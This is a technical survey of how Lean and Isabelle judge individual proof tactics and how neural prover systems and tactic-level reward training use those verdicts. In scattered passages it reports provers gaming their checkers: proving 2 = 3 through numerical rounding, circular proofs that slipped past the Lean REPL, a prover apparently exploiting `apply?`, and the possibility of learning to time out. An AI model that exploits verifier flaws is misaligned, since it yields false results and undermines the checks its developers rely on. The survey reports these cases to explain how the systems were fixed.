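Lean's tactics generally fail when they make no progress, but there are exceptions. `intros`, which moves assumptions from the goal into the list of hypotheses, succeeds even if there are none to move. Lean's `try` and its Isabelle equivalent, `TRY`, can also succeed without changing anything. `TRY` does this by falling back on `all_tac`, a tactic that does nothing. A training scheme that rewarded every accepted step would therefore reward a model each time it repeated `intros`, even if the proof didn't advance.

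Steps that leave the goal unchanged are easy to filter out. Isabelle's `CHANGED` runs a tactic and discards any result identical to the original state. Aesop requires every tactic that a user registers as a rule to either change the goal or fail. Aniva and colleagues designed a small set of tactics so that none can return just the goal it started with.

A tactic can change the proof state without bringing it closer to a proof. For example, applying `symm` twice changes the goal each time but restores the original. An Aesop rule that extracts A from the hypothesis "A and B" leaves that hypothesis in place, so it could apply again and again, making the state longer each time with another copy of A. To prevent this, Aesop checks whether an earlier rule of this kind on the same branch has already added the same statement.

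Counting goals doesn't work either, because splitting a conjunction adds goals and is usually a good idea. Isabelle's best-first search typically ranks proof states by size, assuming that a smaller state has fewer and simpler subgoals. By that measure, `left` and `right` do equally well on 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1, even though `left` leaves the false goal 0 = 1.

A better measure would be the probability that the proof so far can be completed. Kim and Yun interpret their reward scheme as a rough approximation of this probability. In the example, `left` reduces it to zero, but Lean reports no error, so in a failed proof their scheme scores `left` the same as any other step before the first error. They acknowledge this, and count a tactic without an error as a verified step even if it does nothing to close the proof.

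### Why a rejected step may contain good mathematics

A rejection means that one command failed in one state, under one version of the software and one set of limits. The cause is often a slip in wording. To prove i < k from h1 : i < j and h2 : j < k, a user can write `exact Nat.lt_trans h1 h2`. If a model swaps the two hypotheses, or calls the lemma `Nat.less_trans`, Lean rejects the line, even though chaining the two inequalities is the right idea. Kim and Yun's error category includes both type errors and text that Lean cannot parse.

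Running out of time is another cause. By default, Lean limits the work on a declaration to 200,000 "heartbeats", which measure work done rather than seconds. Kocsis (2024), in *A question about Lean*, hit this limit in a proof with deeply nested case distinctions, even on an `exact` step that supplied a term with no free variables. Kim and Yun's experiments used a limit of 15 seconds, so a proof near that limit might pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one.

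The same text can also get different verdicts at different times. Lavino (2024), in *(deterministic) timeout*, reported that code which "used to run just fine" had begun to time out without any edits. Another user asked whether a definition the code relied on had changed. A new version of Lean can also change the verdict. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0, the change most likely to need attention when moving existing proofs to that version is a new default. It is one of a series of changes to how far Lean unfolds definitions when it compares expressions. A dataset of step labels therefore needs to record the Lean version, the library version and the limits.

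Automatic tactics can also fail to prove true statements. According to Lean's documentation, `grind`, a general-purpose automatic tactic, is not designed for problems that branch into thousands of cases, such as large pigeonhole problems. A person can see at once that 101 pigeons don't fit into 100 holes with one pigeon in each, but a search through the possible arrangements may never finish. The `decide` tactic, which evaluates a statement to check whether it is true, does not accept goals that contain local variables. If either tactic fails on such a goal, that is no reason to doubt that the goal is true.

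Some failures are evidence that the goal is false. The `lia` tactic's search is complete for linear integer arithmetic, so if it fails on such a goal without reaching a limit, the goal is probably false. When `decide` fails on 1 ≠ 1, it reports that it has proved the statement false.

A tactic script cannot handle a misspelt name, a timeout and a disproof differently, because Lean's tactic language has no way to distinguish between reasons for failure. A training program can separate them by reading the error messages, but it loses the distinction if it records only "accepted" or "rejected".

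### How much reasoning one step can contain

Lean's documentation includes this problem for `grind`. In any commutative ring (a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication that obey the usual laws), suppose that

$$a+b+c=3,\qquad a^2+b^2+c^2=5,\qquad a^3+b^3+c^3=7.$$

Show that a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴. The Lean proof is the single word `grind`.

On paper, one could write e for ab + bc + ca and d for abc. Squaring the first equation gives 9 = 5 + 2e, so 2e = 4. Two standard identities express the sums of cubes and fourth powers in terms of the lower ones:

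$$a^3+b^3+c^3 = 3\cdot 5-3e+3d,\qquad a^4+b^4+c^4 = 3\cdot 7-5e+3d.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives 6 − 2e, which is 2, so the sum of the fourth powers is 7 + 2 = 9. A teacher might mark five or six steps here and would expect some justification for the identities. Lean records one accepted step, just as it does for `intros` on a goal with nothing to introduce, so the number of accepted steps is a poor measure of how much reasoning a proof contains.

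Users can also combine small steps into large ones. In Isabelle, `THEN` joins two tactics and `REPEAT` applies one as often as possible. If either tactic in a `THEN` fails, the whole command fails, so a model that joins nine good tactics followed by a bad one gets a single rejection, whereas it would get nine acceptances before the rejection if it wrote them on separate lines.

Verdicts on larger steps are better evidence of whether the proof will succeed. A tactic that must either close its goal completely or fail can't leave a dead end behind, unless it fills in an unknown that other goals share. If the entire proof is one step, acceptance means that the theorem is proved. But larger steps produce fewer verdicts, and each rejection gives less information about where the mistake is.

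Aniva and colleagues take the opposite approach and break existing proofs into very small steps. An ordinary Lean tactic can be of any length, since `simp` takes an arbitrarily long list of lemmas and `use` takes an example of any size. Their "atomic" tactics offer only finitely many choices in each state, yet together they can prove every theorem that Lean can. They are meant to make the next step easier for a model to choose and to remove differences between training proofs that reflect only their writers' habits. Even so, the number of atomic steps measures the size of the formal proof more than the difficulty of finding it.

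### Why no program can recognize every dead end

Ideally, a training system would check after every tactic whether the new state is completable, but no program can do this for all states. A state with a single goal and no hypotheses is completable exactly when the goal is provable, so such a program could also decide whether any given mathematical statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

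Alan Turing's 1936 work shows why no program can always tell whether a proof state can be completed. Take any program M and the statement "there is a number n such that M stops within n steps". If M stops, a proof assistant can prove the statement by choosing a large enough n and working through the steps. If M runs forever, the statement is false and, provided the logic is sound, has no proof. A test for completable states would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no program can do. An old Isabelle manual likewise states that theorem proving in predicate logic is undecidable, and most Isabelle users work in a richer logic that contains predicate logic.

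Some restricted problems, such as linear integer arithmetic, are still decidable. Isabelle's automation can also make its search finite by using each general hypothesis only once. According to Isabelle's manual, this is enough for many useful theorems and usually gives an answer in reasonable time, but it fails to prove some true statements. For example, suppose that P holds for a, and that whenever P holds for x it also holds for f x. Proving that P holds for f (f a) requires using the general hypothesis twice, so the restricted search fails.

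If a state is completable, a program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one, although it may take far too long. If the state isn't completable, the program may run forever without establishing that. Sometimes a prover can show that a state is a dead end by disproving one of its goals, as it can with 0 = 1. But some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, so this doesn't always work. Outside the decidable cases, a prover can only estimate whether a state is completable until it finds a proof or refutes a goal.

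## Engineering reports: how prover systems obtain and use a verdict after each tactic

Lean's kernel normally checks a proof term only once it is finished, but a program searching for a proof needs a verdict sooner. It may try thousands of tactics, and if an early one builds a faulty piece of the term, all the work that depends on that piece is wasted. Builders of prover systems therefore try to check each piece as soon as a tactic produces it, which turned out to be difficult.

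### Checking a proof that still has holes

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a prover for several proof systems, including Lean 3, the predecessor of Lean 4. The prover called Lean's kernel after every tactic, because tactics sometimes built incorrect proofs that the kernel was meant to catch. The kernel doesn't support metavariables, which stand for the missing parts of an unfinished proof, so the researchers replaced each one with the input of a function.

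In the proof of "p and q and p" from the background section, `apply And.intro` produces a term with two holes. The first line below shows that term, and the second shows the version for the kernel.

```
And.intro ?left ?right
fun (left : p) (right : q ∧ p) => And.intro left right
```

The second line has no holes. It is a function that takes proofs of p and of "q and p" and returns a proof of the whole statement. If the kernel accepts it, the step is locally sound. Isabelle's goal state at the same point is the theorem P ⟹ Q ∧ P ⟹ #(P ∧ Q ∧ P), which has the same shape. The substitution adds a check to Lean that is already part of Isabelle's design.

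It would also have caught the bug that Gittis reported, in which a tactic proved 2 < ?b for one number without assigning that number to ?b. With ?b turned into an input, the kernel would reject a proof of a specific case, such as 2 < 3, as a proof of 2 < b for arbitrary b. The error would then appear at the tactic that caused it.

A check at every step is only as good as the checker. Lample and colleagues also wrote their own small environment, Equations, for proving identities and inequalities. An early version tested expressions without variables by approximate numerical evaluation, and the model found a way to prove any statement at all. To prove 2 = 3, it applied the same functions to both sides until it reached

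$$e^{-e^{e^2}} = e^{-e^{e^3}}.$$

Both numbers are so small that the computer rounded them to 0, so Equations accepted the equality. The developers then restricted numerical checks to rational numbers, which a computer can evaluate exactly.

### The interface that accepted false proofs and then rejected valid ones

Several Lean 4 provers build on the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), a community program that lets other software run Lean code and apply single tactics to a goal state. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) reports that the REPL originally did not use the kernel to check the terms that tactics inserted. As a result, it accepted incorrect proofs from the paper's own prover for 12 problems in the validation half of MiniF2F.

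One of these problems gives a function σ with σ(x) = 5x − 12 and asks for the x at which σ(x + 1) equals the inverse of σ at x. The answer, 47/24, is correct. The proof reads:

```
rw [h₀] at h₁
by_contra! h
apply h.symm
simpa using h _
```

The second line assumes for contradiction that x ≠ 47/24 and names this assumption h. In Lean, h is a function that turns any proof of x = 47/24 into a contradiction. The last line applies h to an underscore, a placeholder for an argument that Lean must infer. That argument is a proof of x = 47/24, which is the theorem itself, so the proof is circular. When Lean checks the proof as a file, it rejects it with an error that it doesn't know how to fill the placeholder, but the REPL's tactic mode accepted it. A prover trained on such proofs would learn to write underscores in place of the steps it needs to prove.

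In April 2025 the REPL's developers released a fix that checks the full proof term after each tactic. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that this removed all the false acceptances but caused false rejections. These occur when a proof splits into branches that a prover works on separately. Suppose a prover uses `have` to introduce an intermediate claim k. It must then prove k and use k to prove the main goal. The REPL lets it do these independently, but doesn't copy the results of one branch into the other. The branch with the proof of k still has a hole for the main goal, while the branch with the proof of the main goal still has `sorry` in place of the proof of k. Neither branch holds a complete term even though both parts have been proved, so the kernel check fails for the rest of the proof.

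*LeanTree* fixes this by checking only the terms that the latest tactic inserted, each against the goal it fills. If every inserted term fits its goal, the whole proof term is correct too, so each branch can be checked independently of the others. Lample and colleagues had done something similar in Lean 3. This method also takes less computation. If each tactic adds one term of equal size, checking the whole proof term after every step of a forty-step proof means checking 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 terms, whereas checking only the new ones means checking 40.

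Even so, Kripner and Straka export every finished proof as ordinary Lean code and check it again without the REPL or their own method. A final check also matters for *Pantograph*, another interface for Lean 4, because if a buggy tactic discards a metavariable, *Pantograph* can't detect the problem until the end of the proof.

Another false acceptance came from the tactic `apply?`, not from the kernel. The tactic searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and is meant for use while writing a proof. If it stays in the final text, it has the same effect as `sorry`. Kripner and colleagues found it in two published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover from 2025, so those proofs are incorrect. The smaller version of that model had beaten the larger one on some problems about cardinal numbers, and they suggest that the smaller version may have learned to exploit `apply?`. *LeanTree*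 bans the tactic by default.

### Early checks and a final check in Aristotle

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with machine-verified proofs. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes two checks. During the search, a modified version of the REPL can test whether the terms that tactics produce are well typed, which catches errors that the kernel would otherwise find only at the end. When the search finds a proof, the system writes it to a self-contained Lean file and runs Lean on it. This second check looks for kernel errors and lists the axioms the proof uses, so a hidden `sorry` would show up as an unsound axiom.

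Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes a service with four basic operations: run a piece of Lean code, run a tactic on a state, export a state, and import a state. Exporting and importing states lets different machines explore different branches of the same proof. A request includes the compressed goal state, so any machine can handle any tactic. During the IMO, the service used nearly 500,000 processors at once.

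Harmonic saves money by renting machines that the cloud provider can take back at any moment. If a machine is lost while running a tactic, the service sends the request to another one. Without this retry, a search program might treat a lost connection as a rejected tactic and discard a good step.

### Breaking proofs into single steps

Training a stepwise prover on human proofs requires cutting those proofs into steps and checking that each one works alone. *LeanTree* does this for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It splits a `rw` command with several rewrites into one command per rewrite, and moves proofs nested inside other tactics into steps of their own. A newer version, described by Kripner and Straka, also splits `calc` blocks, which chain several equations or inequalities together, into one claim per link. The program then runs the steps from the beginning and keeps the proof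 only if they all succeed.

This still fails for 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs, down from 23.0% in the 2025 version. Lean accepts these proofs as files, so the failures come from the conversion. Some commands act on several goals at once and others reorder them, so they don't fit a scheme in which each step belongs to one goal.

*Pantograph* can check part of a `calc` block. For the goal a + b = b + c, a user can submit only the first link, a + b = a + a, and receive the remaining goal, a + a = b + c. Ordinarily, a program must submit the complete chain and gets one verdict on all of it. Aristotle instead lets the model write several tactics as a single action, with comments between them. The number of verdicts a proof receives therefore depends on the interface as well as on the person or model that wrote it.

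Search programs also save work by treating identical goal states as one. *Aristotle* notes that this isn't strictly safe, because some tactics depend on information that the goal state doesn't show. `aesop`, the usual example, may behave differently in two states that look the same. The developers report that they can work around this in practice.

### Steering a search with the verdicts

The simplest use of a verdict is to discard rejected tactics. In the search by Lample and colleagues, a model takes a goal and generates several tactics, Lean runs them, and the program adds only the accepted ones to its record of the search. The program then chooses which of the many open goals to work on next.

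For this, the program assigns each goal a value between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that it can prove the goal. A solved goal has value 1. A goal has value 0 if Lean has rejected every proposed tactic, or if the accepted ones led only to other goals of value 0. For all other goals, a trained model called a critic supplies the estimate. When a tactic splits a goal, the value of the original is the product of the values of its parts:

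$$v(g) = \prod_{c} v(c)$$

where c runs over the new goals. If a tactic splits a goal into one that is already solved and one that the critic rates at 0.1, the original gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If two parts are rated at 0.5 each, it gets 0.25. The formula assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the other, which Lample and colleagues call a simplification. The program averages these values over repeated visits and favours the tactics with high averages, while still trying some that it has rarely visited.

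A value of 0 may mean only that the model never proposed the right tactic. When every proposal fails, the rejections give little indication of what to try next. AlphaProof can return to a goal and sample new tactics for it. Kripner and Straka adopted this method for their prover, NanoProof.

Critics need careful training for the same reason. Lample and colleagues compared three setups in the Equations environment. The system proved 78.1% of the test identities with a critic trained on graded estimates, 65.6% with no critic, and 63.1% with a critic trained to output 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others. Treating every unsolved goal as hopeless was therefore slightly worse than having no critic. On Metamath, a proof system based on substitution, the all-or-nothing critic did better than no critic and scored within about a percentage point of the graded one.

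AlphaProof's values estimate the penalty still to come, at 1 per tactic. NanoProof, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, gives a finished proof a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, or the number of tactics along its longest branch. If one tactic splits a theorem into two goals, which then take three and five tactics, the proof contains nine tactics, but its depth is 1 + 5 = 6, so the reward is −6. This reward encourages short proofs and proofs that split into independent parts. NanoProof's critic learns to predict this reward for each goal.

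The two kinds of critic also learn from different examples. NanoProof's critic learns only from finished proofs, so its training data contain no dead ends. The critic of Lample and colleagues also learns from goals where every attempt failed.

#### Splitting goals and finding dead ends

When a tactic produces several goals, a program can work on them separately if they share no unknowns, called metavariables. *LeanTree* keeps together only the goals connected by shared metavariables. If a prover applies transitivity to 2 ≤ 5, for example, the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 stay together until a tactic gives ?m a value. *Aristotle* is more cautious and keeps all the new goals together if any of them contains a metavariable.

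A proof must settle all the separated goals, so Aristotle starts with the one that looks hardest. If that goal can't be proved, the program has spent no time on the easier ones.

In any state with a single goal, Aristotle can also look for a dead end by trying to prove the goal's negation. For example, the bad `left` step on 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1 leaves the goal 0 = 1, and a proof of 0 ≠ 1 would let the program prune that branch. These attempts use some of the search budget, and they help only when the prover can prove the negation.

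Wasted steps are easier to find when they lead back to a goal already on the path from the theorem, as the second of two `symm` steps does. NanoProof discards these tactics, and Kripner and Straka found that this removed 18% of the tactics Lean had accepted in one representative run.

Finished proofs still contain many useless steps. NanoProof therefore tries to shorten each proof by deleting a tactic, running the later ones without it, and keeping the change if the proof still works. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Lean had accepted all 30 tactics in a proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), but the proof still worked with only 3 of them.

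When Lample and colleagues trained their model on all the proofs it had found in Equations, including proofs of intermediate goals, it proved 40.6% of the test identities. Training on only the shortest proof of each goal raised this to 78.1%. Every tactic in both sets was correct by Lean's standard of local soundness, or its equivalent in Equations, so the difference came from which correct steps the model learned to imitate.

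#### How much the goal state helps

An interface returns the new goal state along with the verdict, and the goal state may be more useful. Kripner and colleagues tested this with Llemma-7B, an open model from 2023, giving it ten attempts at each MiniF2F test problem. The model solved 9.6% of the problems when it wrote a whole proof at once, 5.3% when it wrote one tactic at a time without seeing the goal state, and 18.4% when it wrote one tactic at a time and could see the state. Writing step by step therefore helped only when the model could see the goal state. This is a small experiment with a weak model, and stronger models may be better at tracking the goals without being shown them.

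### Cutting a failed proof at its first error

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (Xin et al., 2024) combines whole proofs with step-by-step feedback. The model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it. If there is an error, the program keeps only the text before the first one and adds the current goal state as a comment. The model then writes a new ending from there.

If a forty-line proof fails at line 31, the model can therefore keep the first thirty lines. It loses lines 32 to 40, even if some were good. The model also needs far fewer exchanges with Lean than a prover that stops after each tactic.

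A proof can go wrong before the line with the first error. If line 12 is a `left` that leads to an unprovable goal, but the first error appears on line 31, every new ending from line 31 will fail. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 partly avoids this by storing the accepted lines as a tree and searching it, so it can also resume from an earlier line.

### Isabelle: from single commands to proof sketches

PISA, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, is an interface to Isabelle that lets a Python program send one proof command at a time and receive the new proof state or an error message. Isabelle's kernel produces each state as a theorem, so PISA does not need the special handling of holes that Lean interfaces use.

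Isabelle also has an unusually strong automatic proof tool, Sledgehammer. It selects facts that may be relevant to a goal, passes them to external provers and, if one succeeds, tries to turn the result into a proof that Isabelle's kernel can check. Thor, a 2022 system by Jiang and colleagues, uses a language model trained to choose between writing a step itself and calling Sledgehammer. Thor proved 57% of the Isabelle theorems in a test set, compared with 39% for the language model alone.

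In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, also from 2022, a language model writes an informal proof, then translates it into an Isabelle outline that states the main claims and leaves gaps between them. Automatic tools try to fill each gap. On competition problems, this raised the automatic prover's success rate from 20.9% to 39.3%. Each verdict applies to a claim in the outline, which is larger than a single tactic and closer to a line of a written solution.

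*Pantograph* reproduced the method in Lean, with GPT-4o writing the outlines and three standard tactics filling the gaps. The system solved 14.7% of MiniF2F's test problems with one outline per problem and 28.4% with three.

In more recent work on Isabelle, *IsaMini* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write in a simplified proof language that leaves more of the detail to an improved Sledgehammer. It has fewer kinds of command, so there are fewer ways for Isabelle to reject a sound idea because of its wording. A model trained to write this language proved 69.1% of the theorems in the PISA test set at the first attempt.

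### Whole files and error lists

Many of the strongest Lean systems write complete proofs, compile them and read the errors. The table gives the results Kripner and Straka report on MiniF2F's test problems. The systems differed greatly in computing power and number of attempts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the method.

| System | What the model writes between checks | Problems solved |
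|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover | a whole proof | 99.6% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, with a separate planning model | one tactic | 95.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | a whole proof | 88.1% |
| NanoProof | one tactic | 50.8% |

NanoProof's low score reflects its size. It has one billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on modest hardware so that other groups could reproduce it. They consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large general ones given the same amount of computing. Among the strongest systems, *Aristotle* points out that Seed-Prover and Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the same IMO, Seed-Prover by revising whole proofs and Aristotle by searching step by step. The lead on other benchmarks had also alternated between the two methods for two years.

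By 2026 the distinction had become less clear. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the prover Leanstral-1.5, which receives a theorem and returns a complete proof. Within that single request, the prover works as an agent that compiles its drafts, inspects the errors and repairs them. On problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, successful attempts typically involved about 300 internal calls, and the longest about 3,000. A log that records only the final proof would omit nearly all of these calls.

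MAGENTA starts from a problem in ordinary language. One model solves it informally, a second writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer, and Leanstral tries to prove the statement. If the proof fails, another language model reads the attempt with Lean's error message and labels the failure SYNTAX or MATH. After a SYNTAX error, the prover tries again with the same statement. After a MATH error, the system goes back to the informal solution. In one AIME problem, the first informal solution gave π⁷ instead of the correct π⁶, so the Lean statement was false and repairing the proof could not have helped.

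These labels go beyond Lean's verdict, since Lean reports only where a proof failed. A model assigns them, so they can be wrong. Both kinds of failure were common. With Leanstral as the prover, 58% of the AIME 2026 problems had at least one failure that needed a label because the prover couldn't repair it internally, compared with 83% with GPT-5.6-Sol. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had to revise its solution an average of 5 times per problem because of MATH errors alone, compared with 2 times for a much larger version of the model.

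MAGENTA also uses a model to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem. Leang and colleagues ran the system without this check, using an open model to write the statements. Lean accepted proofs for 11 of the 30 AIME problems, but 5 of those had wrong answers.

Leang and colleagues tested whether the error messages were useful by comparing this system with one that ignored them and drew fresh proofs. On AIME 2026, the full system solved 30 problems and the other solved 29. On IMO 2026, the full system solved all six problems and the other solved one. They conclude that Lean's messages lead the model to proofs it would hardly ever find by chance. But the full system could also change its answer after a MATH error. In the one AIME problem that fresh attempts missed, the first answer was wrong, so every new attempt tried to prove a false statement. The comparison therefore doesn't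 show how much of the gain came from reading the errors and how much from correcting the mathematics.

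## Controlled experiments: training provers with tactic-level rewards

Kim and Yun tested how much Lean's verdicts on single tactics help in training by training two 7-billion-parameter provers with and without the verdicts. Each prover writes a whole proof at once. The tactic rewards helped a little, but much of the gain on MiniF2F remained when the reward no longer distinguished sound tactics from failed ones, so it is hard to say how much the verdicts themselves contributed.

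### From error messages to a number for each token

Kim and Yun start from GRPO, the method from the background section that gives every token in a proof the same weight, called its advantage. If $g(Y_i)$ is Lean's score for proof $Y_i$ in a group, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the advantage is

$$A^{\text{outcome}}_i = \frac{g(Y_i) - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

GRPO limits how far a single update can go. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the proof, and A is its advantage, training maximizes the average (first over the tokens of each proof, then over the group) of

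$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A\big)$$

Here "clip" replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.28 with 1.28. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 28% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. A separate penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

The tactic reward comes on top of this. Kim and Yun split each proof into its tactics and find the first one with an error, number j. The reward for tactic k is

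$$\varphi(T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ d_1 = -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ d_2 = -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

They subtract the group's average score from this reward and add the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \big(\varphi(T_k) - \text{mean}(g)\big) \quad \text{if token } t \text{ is the first token of } T_k$$

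All other tokens keep the outcome advantage alone.

The subtraction adjusts for difficulty, because a failure counts more heavily if most of the group succeeded. The first token usually names the tactic, such as `apply` or `have`, and Kim and Yun argue that this choice determines how the proof continues. But the mistake often comes later in the line. In the faulty `exact hq` from the background section, the extra penalty falls on `exact`, which is also the first word of the correct line, `exact hp`. The wrong name, `hq`, gets only the outcome advantage.

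### A group of four proofs

In these experiments the model writes four proofs per theorem. Suppose one succeeds and three fail. The average score is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5, gives slightly smaller numbers.)

| Token | Outcome part | Tactic part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful proof, first token of a tactic | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
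| Successful proof, any other token | +1.73 | none | +1.73 |
| Failed proof, first token of a tactic before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| Failed proof, first token of a tactic from the error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Failed proof, any other token | −0.58 | none | −0.58 |

A sound step in a failed proof still gets a penalty nearly as large as the one for the step that failed. The two penalties differ by 0.05, while subtracting the group average adds 0.25 to each. The word `apply` in a sound `apply And.intro` even gets a larger penalty (−0.88) than the mistaken `hq` (−0.58).

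Penalizing a sound step that occurs only once, in a failed proof, makes that step less likely. If the model tried many continuations from the same point and all of them got the same penalty, the effects would roughly cancel, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1. But with four proofs per theorem, the model seldom reaches the same point twice after the first few tactics.

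If all four proofs fail, the outcome part is zero, so the tactic part is the group's only training signal. It is −0.05 for the first token of each tactic before the error and −0.1 from the error on, so it penalizes sound tactics too, but half as much as the failed one. If all four proofs succeed, both parts are zero.

Small groups often contain no successful attempt. If a model has a one-in-eight chance of proving a theorem, four attempts all fail 59% of the time. With 24 attempts, the figure is 4%. Tactic rewards can therefore help most when the problems are hard or the developer can't run many attempts.

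Kim and Yun give proofs that exceed the time limit 0 for the outcome and 0 for every tactic. In a group with no success, a timed-out proof gets no penalty, while a proof with nine sound tactics and one bad one gets a penalty on every tactic. A model could in principle learn to run out of time instead of making mistakes. Average proof length stayed stable during training, so there is no sign that the model learned to do this by writing longer proofs.

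### Small gains, and a doubt about their cause

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 samples from a dataset of 3.26 million proofs, which took less than a day on four graphics processors. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover STP-Lean improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a gain of about six of the 244 test problems, but fell from 19.1% to 19.0% on ProofNet. With 32 attempts, it gained 1.2 percentage points on MiniF2F and 1.4 on ProofNet.

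The table shows STP-Lean's scores with 64 attempts after several kinds of training. The ± figures are standard deviations. All the scores come from the final version of each trained model, so the standard deviations probably reflect chance in sampling proofs, and the scores might vary more if the training were repeated.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
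| Outcome reward only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both rewards (the standard version) | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
| Both, with −0.5 from the first error on | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 18.6% ± 0.8 |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| Both, without subtracting the group average | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
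| Both, with the tactic reward on all tokens | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
| Both, with the tactic reward on the last token | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |

The standard version scored 1.3 points higher on MiniF2F than the version trained with the outcome reward alone, a difference of about three problems. On ProofNet, no version beat the original model at this number of attempts. Kim and Yun's other prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, scored 57.8% ± 0.4 on MiniF2F with both rewards and 57.4% ± 0.4 with the outcome reward alone. On ProofNet, it scored 18.5% ± 0.3 and 17.6% ± 0.8, respectively. It scored higher with both rewards on each benchmark, but the differences are no larger than the noise.

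The version that gives −0.1 to every tactic in a failed proof ignores where the error is. On MiniF2F it scored half a point below the standard version, which is within the noise, and with 32 attempts it scored slightly higher. If Lean's verdicts on single tactics were responsible for the gain, this version should have lost most of it. Increasing the penalty for failed tactics to ten times the penalty for sound ones also made no difference. So on MiniF2F, the benefit may come mainly from the extra weight on the first word of each tactic, along with some signal from groups with no successes.

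The evidence for using the verdicts is stronger on ProofNet, where the equal-penalty version did about a percentage point worse than the standard one with both 32 and 64 attempts. Kim and Yun consider separate penalties essential because equal ones gave inconsistent results across the two benchmarks. But one point on ProofNet is about two problems, and the noise can be almost as large. For example, the model trained on tactic rewards alone solved 18.3% of ProofNet with 32 attempts and 17.9% with 64, although extra attempts can't undo a solved problem.

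The gain also depended on placing the reward on the first token of each tactic. Kim and Yun also tried placing it on the last token, on all the tokens, and on the first token plus the 10% of tokens the model was least certain about. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, all three scored slightly below training with no tactic reward. They explain this by saying that the opening word is the real decision in a Lean step, which is plausible. But only one of the four placements worked, so luck may also have played a part.

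Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards that came after it, as many reinforcement learning methods do. This version scored 57.5% on MiniF2F, and training was less stable. A five-second time limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, which they attribute to a bias towards short, efficient proofs.

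Any sound step in a failed proof gets the smaller penalty, even when the whole approach is hopeless, as it was in one of their failed examples. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` failed because the goal still contained an unknown function and a choice between two alternatives. Only `omega` got the larger penalty, and the nine substitutions got the smaller one.

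### Where the first-error rule goes wrong

Kim and Yun treat every tactic after the first error as wrong. They reason that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after the mistake continues a text that is already invalid. The rule also prevents training from rewarding lines that have no error message only because Lean stopped before reaching them.

The argument is weaker for proofs with independent branches. In the earlier version of the "p and q and p" proof that has a `case` line for each half, the attempt to prove p fails, but Lean still accepts the line that proves "q and p". The first-error rule gives the accepted line −0.1, the same as the mistake above it.

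In longer proofs, the order of the branches can greatly change how many tactics the rule marks as wrong. Suppose a proof has two branches of ten tactics each, and the only error is in the third tactic of one of them. The rule marks 18 of the 20 tactics as wrong if the faulty branch comes first but only 8 if it comes second, although the mathematics is the same.

Removing the rule lowered STP-Lean's score by 1.0 point on MiniF2F and 0.7 on ProofNet. But this experiment removed it everywhere, including from plain lists where the later lines never ran, so it doesn't show whether the rule is right for branches. A fairer comparison would apply the rule within each branch without affecting the others. LeanTree already checks branches separately during search, so a training program could probably do the same.

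### Reward as a change in the chance of completion

Ideally, a reward for a tactic would measure how much the tactic changes the chance of finishing the proof. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats proof search as a process with states, possible actions, a rule by which the proof assistant turns one state into the next, and a set of solved states. The value of a state can then be defined as the probability that a given model will reach a solved state from it.

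Suppose a model is given the goal 0 = 1 ∨ 1 = 1 again. It writes `right` 50% of the time, `left` 40% of the time, and a tactic Lean rejects 10% of the time. If it always finishes the proof after `right`, its chance of completion starts at 0.5. Writing `right` raises that chance to 1, so it scores +0.5. Writing `left` or a rejected tactic lowers it to 0, so either scores −0.5.

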